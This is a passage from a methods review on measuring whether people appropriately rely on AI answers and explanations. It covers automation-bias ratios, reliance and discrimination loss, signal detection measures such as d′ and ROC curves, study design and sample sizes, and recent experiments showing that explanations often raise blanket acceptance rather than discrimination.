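| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

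These choices can greatly change a reported result. In the invented example without explanations, the person ended with the AI's wrong answer on 16 of the 30 questions the AI got wrong, so over-reliance is 53% on the traditional view. If a researcher counts only the right first answers that the person abandoned, over-reliance is 30%, because the person abandoned 6 of the 20 right first answers that the AI disagreed with. The appendix to the review divides the same six cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 15%.

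Sixteen of the 22 studies report final accuracy, the most common measure. Ten report relative AI reliance, and nine report relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance rises both when evaluators get better at telling right answers from wrong ones and when they accept whatever the AI says, so a study that reports only this measure cannot distinguish the two.

The dominance measures are ratios of odds. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, set out the formulas. For right first answers that meet wrong advice, the ratio, known as automation bias, is:

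Automation bias = [abandoned / (N − abandoned)] ÷ [kept / (N − kept)]

Here "abandoned" and "kept" are the numbers of such answers that the person gave up and kept, and N is the total number of questions. A matching ratio, detrimental algorithmic aversion, covers cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right. It divides the odds of keeping the wrong answer by the odds of adopting the right advice. Lower values are better for both ratios.

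In the invented example, explanations raise automation bias from 0.39 to 1.00 and lower aversion from 1.57 to 0.64. Both ratios are needed to see that this is again blanket acceptance. Casolin and colleagues point out that the dominance ratios capture the same effects as the two relative measures, and they prefer the relative measures because percentages are easier to interpret. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a score of 50% on the relative measure.

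Campagner and colleagues applied a wider set of such measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but the AI's effect on the quality of those decisions varied widely between studies. In the MRI study, the researchers found that clinicians' attachment to their first answers undermined much of the AI's potential benefit.

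### Wrong amount or wrong cases

All the measures so far score a decision by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. An evaluator can't know that in advance, and accepting a wrong answer can be the best decision if nothing distinguishes it from many right ones.

Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each source is to be right, given that information. The ideal decision-maker has to choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues define the person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they follow the AI, and then calculate three reference scores:

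- **Rational baseline:** the score from always using the source that is better on average, whether that is the person's first answers or the AI.
- **Rational benchmark:** the score from choosing the source that is more likely to be right in each disagreement.
- **Benchmark at the person's own reliance level:** the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, but in the cases where the AI has the greatest advantage.

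The distance between the rational benchmark and the person's actual score then splits into two losses:

Reliance loss = (rational benchmark − benchmark at own level) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Discrimination loss = (benchmark at own level − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Because the calculation uses scores, researchers can also penalize some mistakes more than others.

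Suppose the 40 disagreements in the invented example fall into two kinds that an attentive person could recognise. On 20 of them, the AI is right 80% of the time, and on the other 20, the person is right 80% of the time. The baseline is 70 correct answers, whether the person always follows the AI or always keeps their first answer. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the questions where it is stronger and gets 50 + 16 + 16, or 82.

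Without explanations, the person followed the AI in 14 disagreements (35%) and scored 72. Someone who followed it in 14 well-chosen disagreements would average 78.4. The reliance loss is therefore 3.6/12, or 30%, and the discrimination loss is 6.4/12, or 53%. The table also shows the same person with explanations and two people who can't tell good advice from bad.

| Evaluator | AI followed in disagreements | Score | Benchmark at own level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
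|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 72 | 78.4 | 30% | 53% |
| With explanation | 55% | 72 | 80.8 | 10% | 73% |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 70 | 70 | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin in each disagreement | 50% | 70 | 82 | 0% | 100% |

Discrimination loss depends on how often a person follows the AI, so it does not measure how badly they discriminate. The person who always follows the AI has no discrimination loss, because they never choose which advice to follow. The coin-tosser discriminates no worse but has the largest possible discrimination loss. Explanations moved the person in the example closer to the best amount of reliance, so their discrimination loss grew even though their score and acceptance gap stayed the same. The split is useful for deciding what to fix, but researchers still need H and F, or their equivalents for disagreements, to tell whether discrimination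 changed.

### Three reanalyses

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was far more accurate than people alone. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the rational baseline, because people's own answers added almost nothing to the AI's. No explanation could have helped people beat this AI by much, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. Both losses are also measured as shares of the very small gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so small differences in score look large.

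People who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words, but a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues infer that the statement helped people recognise when to follow the AI. That is hard to accept if the accuracy figure was the same for every review, because it could not have shown which verdicts were wrong. People who saw the statement also accepted the AI's verdicts more often, which can reduce the discrimination loss even if they were no better at choosing which verdicts to accept.

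The reanalysis of the law-test questions from Bansal and colleagues is more informative, since people and AI were about equally accurate. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and Guo and colleagues confirm that people in every group followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. But this over-reliance lowered their scores very little. Most of the gap between their scores and the benchmark was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped these people little, because they needed help seeing which of its answers to doubt.

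The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, bears on whether researchers should ask for first answers at all. People predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the main reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, which suggests that they followed the AI at a better rate but were no better at choosing when to follow it. However, the appendix repeats the calculation by another method and describes the difference in reliance loss as going the other way, so the reliance result is uncertain.

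### The overfitting problem

The rational benchmark depends on how likely the AI is to be right given everything on the screen, and researchers have to estimate this from their own data. When every question is a different piece of text, each appears with only one correct answer. Calculating the benchmark directly from such data amounts to assuming that the ideal decision-maker could have known that answer, which sets the benchmark higher than people could be expected to reach.

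In the invented example, using the answer key would raise the benchmark from 82 to 90, because someone with the key would pick the right source in all 40 disagreements. Without explanations, the person's discrimination loss would rise from 53% to 60%, while the reliance loss would stay at 30%. The extra loss does not reflect poor judgement, because the person could not have worked out from the screen which answers were right.

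Guo and colleagues treat this inflated benchmark as an upper bound. They also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar questions and choosing the better source for each group as a whole. Grouping discards information, so it can only lower the ideal score, as long as the groups are not so small that they reproduce the answer key. To guard against groups that small, they form the groups on one part of the data and check that the estimated scores are similar on the rest.

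Their main results use the upper bound, which favours finding a large discrimination loss. But the law-test result also holds with the lower bound, where reliance loss is still modest and discrimination loss still dominates. However, the law test had only 20 questions, which many people answered, and Guo and colleagues describe a random split of the experimental data. If answers to the same question fell on both sides of the split, the check could not fully detect a benchmark overfitted to those questions. Setting aside whole questions would be a stricter check, but with only 20 it would leave very little to test on.

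## What the measures assume and how to design a study

The acceptance gap (H − F) and d′ can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In the invented example, explanations raised H from 80% to 95% and F from 40% to 70%, so the gap fell from 40 to 25 percentage points while d′ barely changed. Collecting more data of the same kind would not settle whether discrimination got worse, because nobody disputes the values of H and F.

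### What each measure takes for granted

A good measure of discrimination stays the same when an evaluator only becomes readier to accept answers. Choosing a measure therefore means assuming a shape for the ROC curve, which shows how H and F rise together as readiness increases. Using the gap assumes a straight line with a slope of 1, while using d′ assumes a symmetric bowed curve.

Two other common measures also imply specific shapes. Logistic regression uses the odds ratio, [H/(1 − H)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)], which implies almost the same curve as d′. The ratio H/F, which determines false trust at a given AI accuracy, implies a straight line through the origin.

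The table starts from the evaluators who saw no explanations (H = 80%, F = 40%). The middle columns give the H that each measure predicts if only the evaluators' readiness to accept answers changes.

| Measure | H when F is 10% | H when F is 60% | H when F is 70% | Value without and with explanations | Verdict on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H − F | 50% | 100% | Impossible | 40 points, 25 points | Worse |
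| d′ | 43% | 91% | 95% | 1.09, 1.12 | About the same |
| Odds ratio | 40% | 90% | 93% | 6.0, 8.1 | Better |
| H/F | 20% | Impossible | Impossible | 2.0, 1.4 | Worse |

("Impossible" means that H would have to exceed 100%.)

d′ and the odds ratio disagree less than they appear to. When F is 70%, d′ predicts an H of 95% and the odds ratio predicts 93%, while the actual H is 95%. The apparent improvement in the odds ratio therefore comes from a difference of less than two percentage points in H. Small differences in percentages become large differences in odds near 0% and 100%.

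Researchers face the same problem when they test for an interaction, which is whether explanations affect acceptance of right and wrong answers differently. An analysis of variance on percentages tests for a change in H − F, logistic regression for a change in the odds ratio, and probit regression for a change in d′. With a large enough sample from the invented example, the analysis of variance would show a significant loss of discrimination and the logistic regression a significant gain.

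All four measures agree when explanations raise H and lower F, as explanation A did in the first example. They can contradict each other only when H and F move in the same direction, which is what happens when explanations make people agree more.

### Testing which shape fits

An experimenter can test these assumptions by measuring several points on the ROC curve instead of one, most easily by asking for confidence ratings. If evaluators accept 10% of wrong answers, the straight line for H − F predicts that they accept 50% of right ones, while the curves for d′ and the odds ratio predict 43% and 40%. A few hundred judgements can distinguish H − F from d′, but distinguishing d′ from the odds ratio would take thousands, so a conclusion that holds for only one of those two is unreliable.

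The experimenter can also vary the incentives, paying a larger bonus for catching wrong answers in one block and for accepting right ones in another, and then plot H and F for each block. However, people usually shift their thresholds less than the payments warrant, which leaves the points too close together to show the curve's shape. Higher pay for catching mistakes may also make people check more carefully, which would move them to a different curve.

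A forced choice avoids the threshold for accepting an answer. The evaluator would see a right and a wrong AI answer to the same question, each with its explanation, and choose the one they think is right. Even someone who finds every explanation convincing has to pick one. If people don't favor one position on the screen, the share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve, whatever the curve's shape. This design can't measure how readily people accept a single answer, which still requires an accept-or-reject experiment.

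### The belief-bias dispute

*When more data steer us wrong* (Rotello, Heit and Dubé, 2014) describes how a test of the ROC's shape overturned a conclusion that psychologists studying belief bias had held for about 30 years. Belief bias is people's tendency to accept an argument because they find its conclusion believable. In these studies, people read two premises and judge whether a conclusion follows from them. They accept about 70% of invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", but only about 10% of arguments with the same invalid structure when the conclusion is unbelievable, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive".

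A believable conclusion, like a persuasive explanation, can make people accept a bad answer. The three researchers published these acceptance rates in 2010, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Conclusion | Valid arguments accepted (H) | Invalid arguments accepted (F) | H − F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 86% | 61% | 25 points | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.94 | 0.00 |

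Earlier researchers compared the gaps and concluded that people reason better when a conclusion is unbelievable. Several theories tried to explain why, including one that people look harder for flaws in conclusions they doubt. But the size of the effect depends on the scale. Believable conclusions reduce the gap by 31%, d′ by 14% and the log odds ratio by 9%.

The 2010 experiments also collected confidence ratings, and the ROCs drawn from them were curved. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on a single curve, so the researchers concluded that believability made people more willing to accept arguments but did not affect how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. The two values of d′ still differ because that curve was not quite symmetric. A calculation from the table shows that one curve passes through both points if people's impressions of valid arguments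 are 1.22 times as widely spread as their impressions of invalid ones.

Critics replied that simple valid-or-invalid responses fit a straight line, even if confidence ratings trace a curve, and that belief bias involves more than readiness to accept. Later experiments gave each side some support. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) found no belief bias in two experiments where people saw two arguments together and chose the valid one. But Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that believability affected how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones when the arguments were complex, though not when they were simple. According to a summary of their work in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, the effect also depended on high cognitive ability and unlimited time.

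When researchers pooled 22 studies with 993 participants, average discrimination was almost identical for believable and unbelievable conclusions. One of those studies also gave 182 people three trick questions that test whether they think past an intuitive answer. People who solved at least one had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For people who solved none, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55, a negligible difference. So the old conclusion that people discriminate better when a conclusion is unbelievable doesn't hold for people in general, though it may hold for careful reasoners. There were signs of a similar split in the JEE-Bench results between evaluators who can check an answer and those who can't, so a study should record whether each evaluator can.

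Believable conclusions lower c, but a lower c alone can't show whether people relax their standard for accepting an argument or find every argument stronger. In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) varied believability between groups of people, used a more elaborate model, and concluded that the standard changes.

### Training against misinformation

The second precedent reverses the problem with explanations, because the treatment made people accept less instead of more. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games that show players common techniques for producing misinformation, in the hope that they will recognise them later. In most experiments, people rated news items before and after playing, while a control group played Tetris or did nothing. Researchers took lower ratings for fake news as a sign that the games worked.

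In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five of these experiments with ROC curves. They could do this because participants had originally rated the items on a scale. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination, and players became more likely to call any item false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that such general distrust can do more harm than the false beliefs it prevents, as when people reject sound evidence about vaccines.

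Stafford reports in *Helping people spot misinformation* that a second study, with newly collected data, repeated the criticism a year later. Four teams also reran one of the original *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets. In all four reruns, players believed false tweets less after the game, as in the original, but they also believed true tweets less, by the same or nearly the same amount.

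In *Gamified Inoculation Improves Manipulativeness Discernment for Political Misinformation*, however, McDonald, Rayburn Reeves and colleagues (2023) report that a different game and a written guide both improved discernment. Each taught three manipulation techniques. An experiment in India also found better discrimination after *Bad News*, but it used different headlines before and after the game. That comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally difficult or if half the players see them in the opposite order. The evidence against the two original games is fairly strong, but it doesn't rule out that other training can help.

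Misinformation researchers now ask about discrimination directly. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), for example, list it among their research questions in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*. Earlier researchers focused on fake news and often included few true items, so they could easily miss a loss of belief in true news. Studies of AI explanations tend to have the opposite weakness of including few wrong answers.

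### Why replication does not expose a wrong measure

Replication guards against chance results, but Rotello and colleagues point out that an unsuitable measure will give the same misleading result every time. If a treatment changes only how readily people accept answers, a larger sample makes the researcher more likely to find a significant difference on the unsuitable measure.

Police lineups are their most consequential example. A witness may see all the photographs at once or one at a time. Psychologists compared the two methods by H/F, where H is the rate of correct identifications and F the rate of false ones. Across 72 tests with 13,143 participants, the ratio was 7.72 for photographs shown one at a time and 5.78 for photographs shown together. About a third of police precincts in the United States adopted the one-at-a-time method.

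But H/F usually rises when witnesses become more reluctant to pick anyone. Later studies, with 5,411 participants in total, traced ROC curves instead. Rotello and colleagues report that all of these studies found worse discrimination with the one-at-a-time method. The ratio still shows how much an identification should raise suspicion, but police could get a higher ratio with the other method by asking witnesses to choose only when they are confident.

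In another case, 31 laboratories with more than 4,000 participants in total repeated an experiment and confirmed its finding that witnesses who had described a culprit in words were less likely to identify him afterwards. But every lineup contained the culprit, so the laboratories could measure how often witnesses correctly identified him (H) but not how often they picked someone from a lineup without him (F). Their results therefore can't show whether describing a face impairs recognition or only makes witnesses more cautious. Similarly, an experiment that tested explanations only on right AI answers couldn't show whether they helped people recognize right answers or only made them agree more, however many people took part.

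The choice of measure doesn't always matter this much. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyses 14 experiments in which 2,349 people made 32,776 judgements about whether someone was lying. The percentage of correct judgements and the signal detection measure of sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greatest when overall acceptance differs between conditions, as it often does when explanations are added. Rotello and colleagues advise particular caution in that case.

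### Unequal spread and averaging

Even when the ROC is curved, d′ can mislead if it is not symmetric. Suppose impressions of right answers are 1.25 times as widely spread as impressions of wrong ones, perhaps because some right answers are obvious and others surprising. A strict evaluator might accept 56% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.2. If the same evaluator relaxes the threshold and accepts 91% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, d′ falls to about 0.9, although the two sets of impressions haven't changed. Confidence ratings allow researchers to estimate both spreads and to use a corrected measure, dₐ, which divides the distance between the averages by a combined spread:

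dₐ = (average for right answers − average for wrong answers) / √[(variance for right answers + variance for wrong answers) / 2]

Pooling judgements across people can also make discrimination look worse than it is. For example, two evaluators might each have a d′ of 1.1, but one is strict and accepts 43% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while the other is lenient and accepts 95% and 70%. Together they accept 69% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.75. If explanations make only some people much more lenient and don't change anyone's d′, the pooled d′ will still fall. The d′ values for the JEE-Bench experiment came from pooled rates, so they are probably somewhat too low.

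Mixing easy and hard items can make the curve look asymmetric. Suppose people's impressions average 0 for wrong answers, 0.5 for half of the right answers and 2.5 for the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Impressions of all the right answers together then have a standard deviation of 1.41.

This problem affected the belief-bias dispute. When researchers modelled differences among people and among arguments in the 22 pooled studies, impressions of valid and invalid arguments had nearly equal spreads. When they ignored those differences, impressions of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions appeared 1.21 times as widely spread as those of invalid ones. The asymmetry in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from averaging.

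### One regression for both questions

A mixed probit regression can estimate changes in readiness to accept and in discrimination together, while allowing for differences between people and items. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) recommends this kind of model for research on lie detection, where researchers usually average each person's correct judgements, which discards sources of variation.

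Let E be 1 if the evaluator sees an explanation and 0 if not. Let R be +½ if the AI's answer is right and −½ if it is wrong. Leaving out individual differences for the moment, the model is:

Probability of accepting = Φ(b₀ + b₁E + b₂R + b₃ER)

Without explanations, z(H) is b₀ + b₂/2 and z(F) is b₀ − b₂/2. Their difference, b₂, is d′, and their average, b₀, is −c. With explanations, d′ becomes b₂ + b₃ and c becomes −(b₀ + b₁). So b₁ is the drop in c that explanations cause, and the interaction, b₃, is the change in d′.

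| Coefficient | Meaning | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | −c without explanations | 0.29 |
| b₁ | Fall in c with explanations | 0.79 |
| b₂ | d′ without explanations | 1.09 |
| b₃ | Change in d′ with explanations | 0.03 |

If a researcher codes R as 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right answers, b₁ becomes the change in z(F) alone. In this example it would be 0.78, close enough to 0.79 that the mistake would be easy to miss. But an explanation that raised H and lowered F by similar amounts would give a negative b₁, and the researcher might wrongly report that people had become stricter.

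The mixed version adds a personal readiness to accept and a personal d′ for each evaluator. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the basic formula for the lme4 package in the statistics program R. For an experiment in which each person is either in the explanation group or the control group, and each AI answer appears in both, the formula would be:

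`accept ~ explanation * right + (right | person) + (explanation | answer)`

The last term lets answers differ in how often people accept them overall and in how much the explanation changes that. Without it, the researcher treats a few unusually convincing texts as if they represented all explanations, and the confidence intervals come out too narrow.

Ordinal probit regression extends the same framework to confidence ratings by estimating several thresholds instead of one. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses this method to compare how well students with and without dyslexia know when they have spelled a word correctly. The 200 students rated their certainty at three levels. A main effect of group means that the two groups set different thresholds, and an interaction between group and correctness means that they differ in discrimination.

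A paper should report H and F for each condition, the number of judgements each is based on, and the AI's accuracy in the experiment, so that readers can calculate any other measure. A regression table can't replace H and F because its coefficients describe a typical evaluator on a typical answer. Converting them directly into percentages doesn't give the average acceptance rates.

### Choosing the comparison and the answers

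The control group should see the AI's answer without an explanation. If the control group works without any AI, the comparison mixes the effect of the explanation with the much larger effect of seeing an answer. Another group could see a text of similar length that gives no relevant reasons. This would test whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence.

Right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness. If the AI's mistakes are mostly on hard questions, F may be low only because people distrust answers to hard questions. One solution is to use questions that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Each evaluator sees one of the two answers, and every question appears with both across the experiment. Asking the model to argue for an assigned wrong answer is easier, but its explanations may be more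 or less convincing than the ones it gives for its own mistakes.

The number of different wrong answers also affects how precise the estimate is, because each comes with its own explanation. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers by ten points on average, but the effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points. With four wrong answers, this variation alone gives the estimated effect a standard error of ten points, as large as the effect. Recruiting more people can't reduce this error, but using 64 wrong answers reduces it to 2.5 points.

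### How many judgements

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise in F from 40% to 50%. With the usual two-sided 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each condition needs this many judgements of wrong answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the experiment keeps that proportion, only one judgement in ten concerns a wrong answer. Each condition then needs about 3,850 judgements to detect a ten-point rise, compared with 770 if half the answers are wrong. In both cases, about 385 of the judgements concern wrong answers. To detect a five-point rise, each condition needs about 1,530 judgements of wrong answers. With about 100, as in the JEE-Bench experiment, the rise must be about 20 points for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

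These figures are too optimistic because they assume that all judgements are independent. If each person judges m wrong answers and two judgements by the same person have a correlation of r, the researcher has to multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)r. The table uses r = 0.2.

| Wrong answers per person | People per condition | Answers each person judges if half are wrong | Answers each person judges if 10% are wrong |
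|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 154 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 108 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 93 | 40 | 200 |

Going from one wrong answer per person to four reduces the number of people needed per condition by 231, but going from 10 to 20 reduces it by only 15. Even with unlimited wrong answers per person, the researcher would need 77 people per condition.

A study needs more judgements if the effect of explanations varies between answers. In the example where it varies by 20 points, using 64 wrong answers means that this variation accounts for about half of the uncertainty the study can have while keeping an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point rise. The basic requirement then rises from 385 to about 755 judgements of wrong answers per condition, before any correction for repeated judgements. With 31 or fewer wrong answers, no number of people would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

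Detecting a change in discrimination (d′) takes more data than detecting a change in F, because H must be estimated too. If H stays at 80% while F rises from 40% to 50%, d′ falls by 0.25. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a balanced experiment needs about 890 judgements of right answers and 890 of wrong ones per condition. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an experiment needs only about 440 judgements of wrong answers per condition, but about 4,000 of right ones.

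A study that concludes explanations led to blanket acceptance must meet the same demands, because that conclusion includes the claim that discrimination did not improve. A non-significant interaction in a small study can't support that claim. The researcher should decide in advance how large a change in d′ would matter, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a change that large. With 890 judgements of each kind per condition, the interval extends about 0.18 on either side of the estimate, or further once the researcher allows for repeated judgements.

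### Balanced sets and rare errors

Including as many wrong answers as right ones makes an experiment much more efficient. Suppose a researcher collects 800 judgements per condition and F is 40%. The standard error of F is 2.4 points with a balanced set, compared with 5.5 points when only 10% of the answers are wrong.

Pooled accuracy in a balanced set doesn't apply to an AI that is right 90% of the time, but the researcher can reweight it by putting the AI's real accuracy into the formula for pooled accuracy. In this example, the result is 78%, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error would be 1.5 points in an experiment with 10% wrong answers, so the balanced set estimates pooled accuracy slightly less precisely, but it estimates F much more precisely.

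Reweighting corrects the mix of answers but assumes that people behave the same way when mistakes are rare. They may not, and ideal evaluators wouldn't. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an ideal evaluator with a d′ of 1.1, using the best thresholds calculated earlier, accepts 29% of wrong answers when half the answers are wrong and 93% when only 10% are. A researcher who ran a balanced study and reweighted the results would predict that this evaluator catches 71% of the AI's mistakes in real use, but if 10% of answers are wrong there, the evaluator would catch only 7%.

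Real people probably adjust less. The experiment by Peters and Scharlau offers a rough check of this, because the share of wrong advice changed during the session. It was about 10% for the first three blocks, rose to about 25%, 40% and 55% in the next three, and then returned to 10%. Task-level d′ was 2.0 before the errors became frequent, 1.3 to 1.4 while they were frequent, and 2.0 afterwards.

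If people had kept to their average acceptance rates for right and wrong advice throughout the session, task-level d′ would have been about 1.9, then 1.2, then 1.9. The actual pattern is very similar, so people may hardly have changed how they treated the advice, although they reported trusting it less by the end of the bad phase. However, the researchers had told everyone that the AI was very good at the task, and the bad phase lasted only 72 trials. H and F for each phase would be better evidence of whether people treated the advice differently.

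Lie-detection researchers face the same difficulty, since most of their experiments use equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines a well-known meta-analysis in light of this. People tend to believe what they hear, so they judge truths more accurately than lies, and their overall accuracy depends on the proportion of truths in the experiment.

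The most direct solution is to vary the error rate. A researcher could run the main comparison with a balanced set and add two smaller groups, one with explanations and one without, for whom only 10% of the answers are wrong. Those wrong answers should come from the balanced set, so that a difference in F reflects people's behaviour rather than item difficulty. If F is similar at both error rates, reweighting the balanced results is reasonable. If F is much higher when errors are rare, the researcher should use the acceptance rates from the smaller groups to predict real use, and use the balanced groups mainly to estimate d′.

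Researchers should also tell every group the AI's true error rate in the set they will see. People who aren't told will start with expectations from the AI systems they already use, and those who judge many answers will have more chance to correct those expectations than those who judge few. Telling people that the AI is usually right and then showing them a set with 50% wrong answers would make F higher than it would be if they knew the true rate.

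An organisation that already uses an AI can measure F by adding known wrong answers to normal work. If the AI is right 90% of the time and one answer in 20 is a planted mistake, the share of right answers falls only to 85.5%, so evaluators have little reason to change their behaviour. Someone has to remove the planted mistakes before anyone acts on them. The planted mistakes should resemble the system's natural errors, since evaluators may catch artificial ones more easily.

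## What experiments find when right and wrong answers are separated

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 report separate results for right and wrong AI answers, or give enough detail to calculate them. Most found that explanations made people agree more, or feel more confident, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The clearest improvements came when people could compare the answer with something else, such as a source or the output of a calculation.

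### Explanations that made people agree more

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half of the answers were right, half included an explanation, and half included three links to sources, and each person saw all eight combinations once. People received no feedback and did not know how often Theta was right.

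| What people saw | H | F | Pooled accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

(The last three columns follow from the published acceptance rates.)

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes d′ negative. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible.

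Averaged over answers with and without sources, explanations raised H by about nine percentage points and F by about seven. The average d′ rose by only 0.06, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.28. The interval rules out a large improvement in discrimination, so this is fairly firm evidence of blanket acceptance.

Kim and colleagues report no significant interaction with explanations when the outcome is whether people accepted Theta's answer. They do report a significant interaction between explanations and whether Theta was right when the outcome is whether people answered correctly, but this can happen even if discrimination stays the same. If people accept more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong, they get more questions right when Theta is right and fewer when it is wrong.

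People also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. In responses without sources, explanations raised the average rating to about the same level whether the answer was right (from 2.58 to 5.52) or wrong (from 2.81 to 5.51).

Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern when people used an AI to make predictions about individuals. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. They also saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right in about 70% of cases. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 judgements and learned after each one whether they had been correct.

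People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was borderline significant for persuasive explanations and smaller still for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, so the researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every group, but much of the extra reliance in the explanation groups was on wrong predictions. In some groups, reliance on wrong predictions rose more than reliance on right ones.

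This would mean that explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a stronger claim than that explanations made them agree more whether or not the AI was right. The evidence for it is weak because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, they report no significance test for it, and each person saw only about six wrong predictions. In the two persuasive conditions, 23% of people scored higher than the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw the prediction alone, but this difference could also be due to chance.

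### Confidence without better judgement

Explanations can also make people more confident without changing their answers much. Longer explanations had this effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where people's own answers showed that they could add little to the model's.

On the multiple-choice questions, people rated the model's answer and then chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of the same questions, so overriding it slightly lowered their accuracy. Because the model was right on about half of the questions, these figures imply that people chose about 86% of its right answers (H) and about 78% of its wrong ones (F). The resulting d′ is about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 for their confidence ratings, and about 1 for the models' internal probabilities.

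Matching the explanation's wording to the model's confidence improved people's ratings but did not make their own answers more accurate. Someone who correctly doubts the model's answer to a four-option question still has to choose among the other three. People who only had to accept or reject the model's answer might have benefited more.

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning traces with 559 people, who solved ten LSAT-style logical reasoning questions with help from a chatbot that was right on five. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, and another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning. A third group saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. People rated their confidence in each of their own answers and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

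| What people saw | Questions right (of 10) | Own estimate | Average confidence | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 81% | 0.586 |
| Reasoning summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 83% | 0.587 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 81% | 0.562 |

Summaries made people trust the chatbot more but had no detectable effect on their scores. The data rule out an average gain of more than about a quarter of a question. The AUC was also almost unchanged, though here it measures how well people recognised their own correct answers, not the chatbot's.

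People who saw the full trace overestimated their scores the most, by 2.4 questions compared with 1.7 for people who saw only the answer. Their estimates were about the same as everyone else's, so the gap was larger because they scored lower.

The trace may not be the reason people who saw it in full did worse. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model than the GPT-5 used for the other groups, because GPT-5's full reasoning is not available. The researchers chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the quality of the reasoning could still differ. People could also move on without pressing the button that showed the final answer.

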